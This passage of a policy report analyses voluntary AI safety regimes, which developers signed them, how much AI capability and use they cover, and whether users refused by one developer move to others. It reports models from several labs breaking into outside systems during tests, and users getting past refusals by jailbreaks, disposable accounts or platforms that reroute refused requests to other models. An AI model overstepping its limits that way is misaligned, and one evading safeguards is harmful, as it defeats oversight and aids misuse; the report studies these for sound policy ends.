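Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, which applies to every provider on the EU market. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but Meta has to show it in some other way.

Fourteen months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote most of the first draft of a safety regime. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came to him during a state dinner at the White House. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Zuckerberg had been talking there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's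 chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The Accord came from the industry and has no regulator behind it, whereas officials and outside experts wrote the code that Meta rejected, which was backed by a regulator with the power to impose fines. Meta's two decisions are consistent if it objects to outside authority rather than to safety rules as such.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and objected that the rest, particularly the copyright rules, would harm innovation. The safety chapter deals with severe risks and is the most demanding for developers of advanced models. The copyright chapter would have made it easier for publishers and artists to hold the company to a stated policy. But xAI also signed in Seoul, and its safety record since then is among the worst of any large developer. Musk told reporters that the Accord's signers had essentially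 agreed to "grading each other's homework".

### Chinese developers on both sides of the line

Some Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments and others did not, much as American developers split over the EU code. Z.ai, a Beijing company called Zhipu until 2025, was among the first 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign, although their open-weight models are among the strongest in the world.

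Alibaba and DeepSeek have not joined the Seoul regime, but in December 2024 they signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close links to the Chinese government. These commitments overlap with the Western ones on testing, security and transparency. Chinese developers also have legal duties that most Western companies lacked until recently. Under rules from 2023, a provider has to remove unlawful content that its model generates, retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. These rules cover what the public reads and sees, but do not address whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

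An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, looked for signatures from nine leading developers. It found that some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but the only chief executive to do so was Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

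Z.ai gained little protection from taking part at Seoul. Eight months later, in January 2025, the United States put the company on a trade blacklist over alleged help to the Chinese military. A Chinese developer considering a Western regime can see from this that joining will not settle whether Washington trusts it.

### Why developers join

A company's home government explains which regimes it joins better than any other factor. Most members of the White House regimes are American, and all the original members of the Chinese one are Chinese. When the Trump administration presented its pre-release review in August 2026, the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, so they had good reason to want an understanding with the government before releasing a model.

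Governments can also threaten to legislate. The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A company may sign a voluntary text to shape such a law or to make it seem unnecessary, and the Accord attracted people with both aims. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called the Accord only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done.

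Government pressure does not explain everything, since Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the same White House lunch and their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they are not opposed to safety regimes in general. Governments are also divided. AFP reports that in September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, without the support of the United States, China, Britain, France or Russia.

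The law can lead developers to join or to stay out. Signing the EU code lowers a company's legal risk by giving it a recognised way to meet duties it already has. For Meta and xAI, the code also seemed to add risk, since opponents can cite a written copyright policy. Even a promise with no sanction can hurt a company in court. The French lawyer Eric Barbry doubted that anyone would punish companies for breaking the Accord, but he told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore such codes.

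Selling to businesses only partly explains which developers join. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell to large companies that ask their suppliers for evidence of good practice, and all of them signed the EU code. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, did not. But Alibaba, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses in Asia, stayed out of both the Seoul commitments and the code, and the two biggest American cloud companies stayed out of the Accord. Customer demand probably matters most when purchasing checklists include a certificate or signature, as they now sometimes do with ISO/IEC 42001.

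Damage to the industry's reputation helps explain when regimes appear. The chemical industry wrote its code after Bhopal. The Accord followed a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into outside systems during tests, and all four companies signed. If people blame AI companies in general for such accidents, each developer gains from a promise that also covers its competitors, and gains more if the promise requires little of it.

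Developers of both open-weight and closed models join voluntary safety regimes. Mistral, Z.ai and IBM, which all release open-weight models, signed in Seoul. An open-weight developer can keep a promise to test a model before release as well as any other developer, but it cannot promise to withdraw the model afterwards. A regime may also exclude open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the American review covers only closed models with leading abilities that pose a risk to national security. Some open-weight developers worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The review also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most.

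Joining a voluntary safety regime takes a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If a safety team, an auditor and the work of a board committee cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. Yet many small European firms joined the EU code, because its demanding safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and the rest requires little more than paperwork.

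The American regimes mostly keep small developers out by not inviting them. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies took part in discussing the review. The administration has not published the terms, so a developer in Paris or Toronto could not comply even if it wanted to. The benchmarks that determine which models the review covers may be classified. ARI (2026), a Washington group that wants stronger AI rules, and its allies wrote to the president in September asking him to release the framework.

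### Signing and doing

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to assess what all 16 companies had disclosed about their eight 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on the promise to secure the weights of their unreleased models, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

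The scores measure public disclosure, so a zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it has sensibly kept the details of how it protects its model weights private. Nobody outside the company can tell which. This is a weakness in the commitment, because a thief who copied a closed model's weights could run the model without any of its developer's controls. Some promises were also so vague that a company could hardly fail to keep them.

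For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table shows the results beside the companies' signatures.

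| Developer | Seoul | EU code, August 2025 | Accord | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | yes | no | no | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | no | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | yes | safety chapter | yes | 0.65 | D |
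| DeepSeek | no | no | no | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | yes | yes | no | 0.33 | F |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the four highest-scoring signatories account for the whole difference. The other three average 0.62, slightly less than the non-signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were promising what they already did, much like the owners of well-managed forests who were the first to apply for certification.

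Z.ai and Alibaba are the closest comparison because both are Chinese, work under the same national rules and publish open-weight models. Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and Alibaba did not, but two years later neither had published one, and their scores were almost identical. Mistral made the same promise and also signed the EU code, but the Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. Mistral came last of the nine, although it is based in the region with the strictest AI law.

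Meta refused the EU code, yet between December 2025 and July 2026 it rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a fuller safety framework. The Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. The law applied to Meta whether or not it signed the code, which suggests that the deadlines did more to prompt its update than signing would have.

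The Index has weaknesses as a measure of conduct. Five of its ten information-sharing indicators count voluntary commitments, such as signing the EU code, signing in Seoul or answering the Institute's own questionnaire, so a company can raise its score a little by joining. One of the five is about the superintelligence statement, which the Institute organised. Companies that say more about themselves also give the experts more to reward. These weaknesses probably don't explain the wide gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they are a reason to ignore the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba.

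Even the leaders' promises are hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information, but did not name the members or the subjects. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California law now gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents, and New York law gives them 72 hours. In October the Super Intelligence Force also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

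The Accord will change some signatories more than others. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of its practices. Anthropic had committed to third-party audits before the Accord, so hiring an auditor by 31 December adds little there. At xAI, the Institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. An internal team and an outside auditor would be a real change at xAI if the auditor could see the tests and publish its findings, but the published commitments do not say that it can.

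## How much AI capability and use the voluntary regimes cover

The developers of the strongest AI models all signed the White House Accord in September 2026. Two months later, signatories' models may have handled as little as 9% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a reseller of many developers' models. Coverage, the share of AI capability or use that falls under a regime, varies by regime and depends on what one counts and whether a company must keep its promise or only sign.

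### How far ahead the covered models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that every model to hold the top score between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from an American developer. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model above 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6.

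All four American companies later signed the Accord and Moonshot did not, so the Accord covers the whole frontier if one counts only the very best models. That coverage lasts only until outsiders reach the same level, so researchers usually report how many months behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

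The lag varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The two groups used different tests, so the gap may not have widened between July and October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

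### How to compute a lag in months

For each day in the period, Epoch AI finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, and counts the days in between.

How far Kimi K2.6 trailed the leading closed models depends on whether a model must be clearly ahead to count. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind. But these scores have wide margins of error. If Epoch treats a deficit of two or three points as a tie, Kimi K2.6 also matched the leading models of November and December. The next closed models to move ahead came out on 5 February 2026, so the lag falls to two and a half months. Epoch's published average lag of four months treats such small deficits as ties.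 Counting them raises the average to six months.

The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so the average lag over several months is more informative than the lag on a release day.

*How far behind are open models?* uses a simpler method on 17 benchmarks. It divides most of them into steps of five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a step and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

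Both methods give the age of the closed models that open-weight models can now match. Nobody can yet say how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, because open-weight models have not yet matched them.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Public benchmarks understate how far developers outside the voluntary regimes lag behind those inside. Anyone can download the tasks, so a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or accidentally. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones.

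The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability at 800 points and GPT-5.5's at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but the British institute, using its own hacking tests,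 also placed DeepSeek's model at least five months behind.

Underestimates also arise because Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and companies do not always release their strongest models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5, which Z.ai's customers could also have bought, scored 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, scored 57%.

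Some errors make the gap between open-weight and closed models look too large. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower scores. The British institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of open-weight models, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the main private benchmarks.

A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May. On an easy test, all models approach full marks, so the gap shrinks even if the better model is still improving. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on CAISI's hacking challenges they scored 32% and 71%.

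The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, but came behind both on ExploitBench.

Most of these results fit a lag of four to ten months. The higher figures deserve more weight because developers cannot easily prepare a model for tests they have not seen.

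### Tokens, users and money

A model's capability does not show how much people use it. Use is commonly measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models process and developers charge for. The table uses three of the weekly token counts that OpenRouter publishes, taken from *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) and *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

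| Week in 2026 | Total tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 53% | 9% | 38% |

The November figures assign only the nine most-used models to a country, and the earlier ones probably have a similar limit. More than a third of the tokens could therefore have been processed by models from any country. A single developer can also change the totals substantially. In the November week, two DeepSeek models processed 80.5 trillion tokens, or 38% of everything on the platform.

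OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world's AI use. It attracts independent developers who like to switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from an AI developer or through a cloud provider. Its counts also exclude use of the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

Token counts also give cheap models a larger share of use than revenue does. By the British institute's estimate, 100 million tokens in one of its tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If customers spent $1,000 on each, they would buy about 1.2 billion tokens from Anthropic and 84 billion from DeepSeek, so Anthropic would have half the revenue but just over 1% of the tokens. Software agents that work unattended for hours make the comparison harder still, because a single run of 100 million tokens counts as much as 50,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

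American developers' share is larger when measured by spending on OpenRouter. In programming, the largest category, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of customers' spending in the November data. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 10.1%.

The signatories do even better on user counts. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that in late May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world market for AI assistants, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Such estimates can miss people in mainland China, where Google's app store does not operate and local assistants are popular. They also leave out people who use a model inside another company's product. Counts of visits to AI companies' websites have the same gap and also miss use through phone apps.

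Revenue overstates how much AI use a regime covers if its members sell closed models, because developers of open-weight models earn nothing from most downloads. When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, it may keep the income. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, after doubling every year since 2022. Revenue does help show how much a regime's sanctions could hurt a developer. The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is about $3 million, the €15 million cap would apply, and a fine could take more than a tenth of that revenue.

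### Downloads

The best count of downloads is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. People downloaded these models 2.04 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. In March 2025, the American total was nearly twice the Chinese total.

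Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the change. Its 942 million downloads were about 46% of the world total, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama models had. In February 2026, Qwen was also the base for 69% of the new adapted models that Lambert and Brand counted.

Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download to the count. Lambert and Brand also leave out other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. About three-quarters of the downloads were of small models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are less capable than the leading models. Among larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had far more downloads than most others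 of their size, so the American position is stronger than the total suggests.

### Computing power

A regime could also measure coverage by the computing power used to train models. Governments find this attractive because chips are easier to count than abilities. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, a ratio of roughly 86 to 1. Yet Kimi K2.5, released half a year later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index.

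The available estimates are limited. Epoch has published training estimates for the 2025 models of seven leading developers, and the largest estimates for each developer total about 6.3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The three that signed the Accord, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for 96% of that total. Excluding xAI, whose figure Epoch calls speculative, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 78% of the remainder. Epoch gives no estimate for most of the leading closed models of 2026. Training estimates also leave out the computing power that companies use to run their models for customers, which would better indicate how much the models are used.

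### The Accord under four measures

The next table applies the Accord's signatory list to 2026 data. The Accord did not exist until late September, so the earlier rows show what it would have covered.

| What one counts | Period | Share belonging to the Accord's signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the highest general scores | May 2026 | 100% |
| Market for AI assistants | Late May 2026 | At least 84% |
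| Downloads of open-weight language models | Total to March 2026 | 29–35% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 16–22 November 2026 | 9–47% |

The 84% combines ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and would be higher if it included xAI's and Meta's assistants. The lower figure for downloads is the total for Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, about 586 million. The upper figure is the total for all American companies, including some outside the Accord, such as Microsoft and IBM.

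The three American models in the top nine on OpenRouter came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which all signed the Accord, and they processed 19.21 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. Even if every unassigned token also went to a signatory's model, the signatories' share would be 47%, so most of the tokens went to models from developers outside the Accord.

The share covered depends as much on the choice of regime as on the choice of measure. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, together had at least 52% of the downloads, so those commitments cover at most 48%. Both companies signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments of December 2024, which therefore cover more of the downloads than any Western regime does. The Chinese commitments also cover at least 44% of the tokens in OpenRouter's November week, counting only DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models.

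All of these shares include every company that signed, whether or not it has kept its promises. Z.ai's model in the November ranking adds nearly six percentage points to the token share of the Seoul commitments, although by June 2026 Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised in them. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments scored just over half on average on disclosure. If they kept their promises to the same degree, a regime with 84% of users would effectively cover about 42%.

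A regime may also leave out some of its members' models. Nolan reports that the American pre-release review covers only closed models, so it would miss OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia also have no more control over the 586 million downloads of their models than Alibaba has over downloads of its own.

### Which measure suits which harm

For catastrophic misuse, the lag between the signatories and outside developers matters more than the signatories' share of users, since an attacker needs only one model that can help. Once outsiders catch up, refusals by the signatories' models no longer stop a determined attacker, even if the signatories still have 95% of the world's users.

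The lag does not show whether a trailing model is already dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At that success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although a real network would have defenders who might notice the failures.

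Epoch AI has found that GLM-5.3 can already do something similar with real software. When given fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model's lag of six to seven months does not protect Firefox users from these attacks.

User share is the better measure for everyday harms, such as scams or bad medical advice, because each case a developer prevents spares someone. The result depends heavily on which figure one uses. In the earlier formula, with 90% of attempts blocked, half of the blocked users moving elsewhere and a relative success of 0.6, coverage of 84% prevents about 530 harms per 1,000 attempts, while coverage of 9% prevents about 58. The higher figure is more realistic for people who use chat assistants, but OpenRouter's shares may be closer to the truth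 for automated spam, which someone would run through the cheapest model available.

None of these measures works for fake nudes. Lambert and Brand count only models that produce text, and the token and assistant figures do not show who makes abusive images. Researchers would need to count the image models that nudifiers use, but many of those are altered copies that no developer tracks.

Downloads are the right measure of how much AI can no longer be recalled. If Alibaba joined every regime, its commitments would apply to its next models, but the copies from its 942 million past downloads would remain with users. That total overstates the danger because most of those copies are small models, which are more useful for spam than for cyberattacks. Downloads of the largest models are a better measure for severe risks. DeepSeek's R1, the most downloaded model with more than 250 billion parameters,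 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026.

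## Whether blocked users move to developers outside the regime

In the earlier formula, the value of a refusal depends on the share of blocked users who move to an outsider (d) and on how well the outsider's model serves them compared with the model that refused (s). No AI developer has published a measurement of d. Researchers know more about s because they can give two models the same task. Both differ between businesses doing lawful work, people who want to cause harm, and rival developers who want to train their own models on another model's outputs.

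### Ordinary customers

When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, one of its executives accepted that it would probably lose some business to competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Barred firms could switch to capable Chinese models, and people in China could still reach Claude through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anthropic has not said how many switched or used a VPN. After OpenAI cut off software developers in China in July 2024, Chinese AI companies offered them free usage and help with moving. The offers show that these companies expected customers to switch, but not how many did.

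In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer at once, on a date no customer chose, which could have made the suspension more informative about whether users move to other developers. But Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026) notes, so the easiest move was to another Claude model. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) called the shutdown a warning to business customers. Customers who heed it may add a second supplier without leaving the first.

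Many companies have moved to Chinese models without being blocked from other models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spent seven months examining why American firms adopt Chinese models. It took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The main reasons were cost, the freedom to customise a model, and performance close to that of the leading models. The large Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter is therefore mostly evidence about price, not about blocked users moving. The price advantage also depends on the task. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

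For lawful customers, d is probably high wherever a comparable model is on sale, but this is a guess based on what is available. Their switching also matters less for safety, since a software firm that moves from Claude to Qwen will usually do the same harmless work.

### Malicious users who leave

The clearest case of displacement comes from biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had built it to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. This happened automatically, so the scientists did not have to look for another provider, and d was close to 1 for those requests.

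Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the research continued. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also does not name the competitor, which may belong to the same voluntary regimes as Anthropic.

Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, stayed with Anthropic. Filters on its stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher spent several weeks using two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A refusal can therefore reduce harm even when the blocked user finds a substitute, if the substitute is worse.

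Sometimes an operation hardly depends on the AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort had thousands of fake accounts, AI models (many of them Chinese) running on its own computers, and at least hundreds of staff, who could write a plan themselves.

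Offenders also use several models at once, a growing pattern according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one actor OpenAI had disrupted also appeared in an Anthropic report. A China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude for its fake personas, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. An offender like this already has accounts elsewhere, which makes it easier to move after a ban.

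### Malicious users who come back

Many offenders go to great trouble to keep using models from the companies that ban them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed hackers who pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and others who tried to use software that registers premium accounts automatically. A ban does little to hinder hackers with a steady supply of disposable accounts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake news, and a hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on other customers' stolen access keys. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

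A few cases are harder to explain if models from developers outside the regime are good substitutes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese networks that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT even though they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models.

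Threat reports overstate the share of offenders who return to the covered models, because each company sees only the people who use its own products. A criminal who moves to a downloaded model and stays there disappears from every company's records, while one who keeps returning appears again and again. This bias weakens the reading that offenders prefer the covered models because they are better, which would put s well below 1. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* raises the same problem about Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The most skilled attackers may have avoided Claude because Anthropic monitors it.

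Google had the same problem in May 2026, when it reported a previously unknown software flaw that criminals had planned to exploit on a large scale. Based on the style of their code, Google had high confidence that they had used an AI model. It did not think the model was Gemini, but it could not say which one they had used.

An attacker breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The breaches show what an attacker can do with a model from a developer outside the regime. They are not yet evidence of displacement, because nobody has shown that a covered developer had turned the attacker away first.

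People who return with a new account also reduce the benefit of a rule, but in the formula they lower b, the share of attempts that developers block. In the earlier example, a rule prevents 441 harms per 1,000 attempts. If three in ten blocked users open another account with the same developer and succeed, b falls from 0.9 to 0.63 and the rule prevents 309 harms. Developers outside the regime don't cause this loss, and the original developer can reduce it with better identity checks.

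The threat reports show that some blocked offenders move to other developers and others return. The reports can't be used to estimate how often either happens, because companies publish the cases they find most notable and leave out the people who gave up.

### How well outsiders' models serve them

Models from developers outside the regime may also refuse harmful requests. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Later Chinese models refuse more. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, but even testers with little skill could get past its safeguards.

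CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's code. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking despite its safeguards.

CAISI's results understate the danger because CAISI did not test copies modified to remove their refusals. Chinese evaluators have also found risks. In July 2025, CAICT, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and put one in its "controllable risk" category, three in low risk and nine in medium risk. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the institute's published results are anonymous, which makes it hard to compare particular models.

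Capability tests allow rough estimates of s. The table divides the outsider's score by that of a leading American model. The testers switched off the American developers' separate filters, so the American scores show what a blocked user would have gained if the covered developer had not intervened.

| Task | Outsider's model | Covered model | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved | GLM-5.2: 39% | Claude Opus 4.8: 48% | 0.81 |
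| Hacking challenges solved | GLM-5.2: 39% | GPT-5.5: 71% | 0.56 |
| Progress towards attacks on Chrome's code | GLM-5.2: 21% | Claude Opus 4.8: 38% | 0.56 |
| Simulated company network fully compromised | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Two best closed models: 6 and 7 of 10 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Full control of the target in the Chrome tests | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average | 0 |

The estimates fall as the task gets closer to a complete attack. A model that manages half the steps of a break-in may still be useless to someone who cannot do the rest, so an average score can overstate how much an outside developer's model helps. A skilled attacker, though, can supply the missing steps.

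The figures in the table date from July 2026 and are already out of date. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. For someone whom Anthropic had refused access to Mythos Preview in April, s for that task may have risen from about 0.4 with GLM-5.2 to nearly 1 with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of the hacking risk, but the weights are now public.

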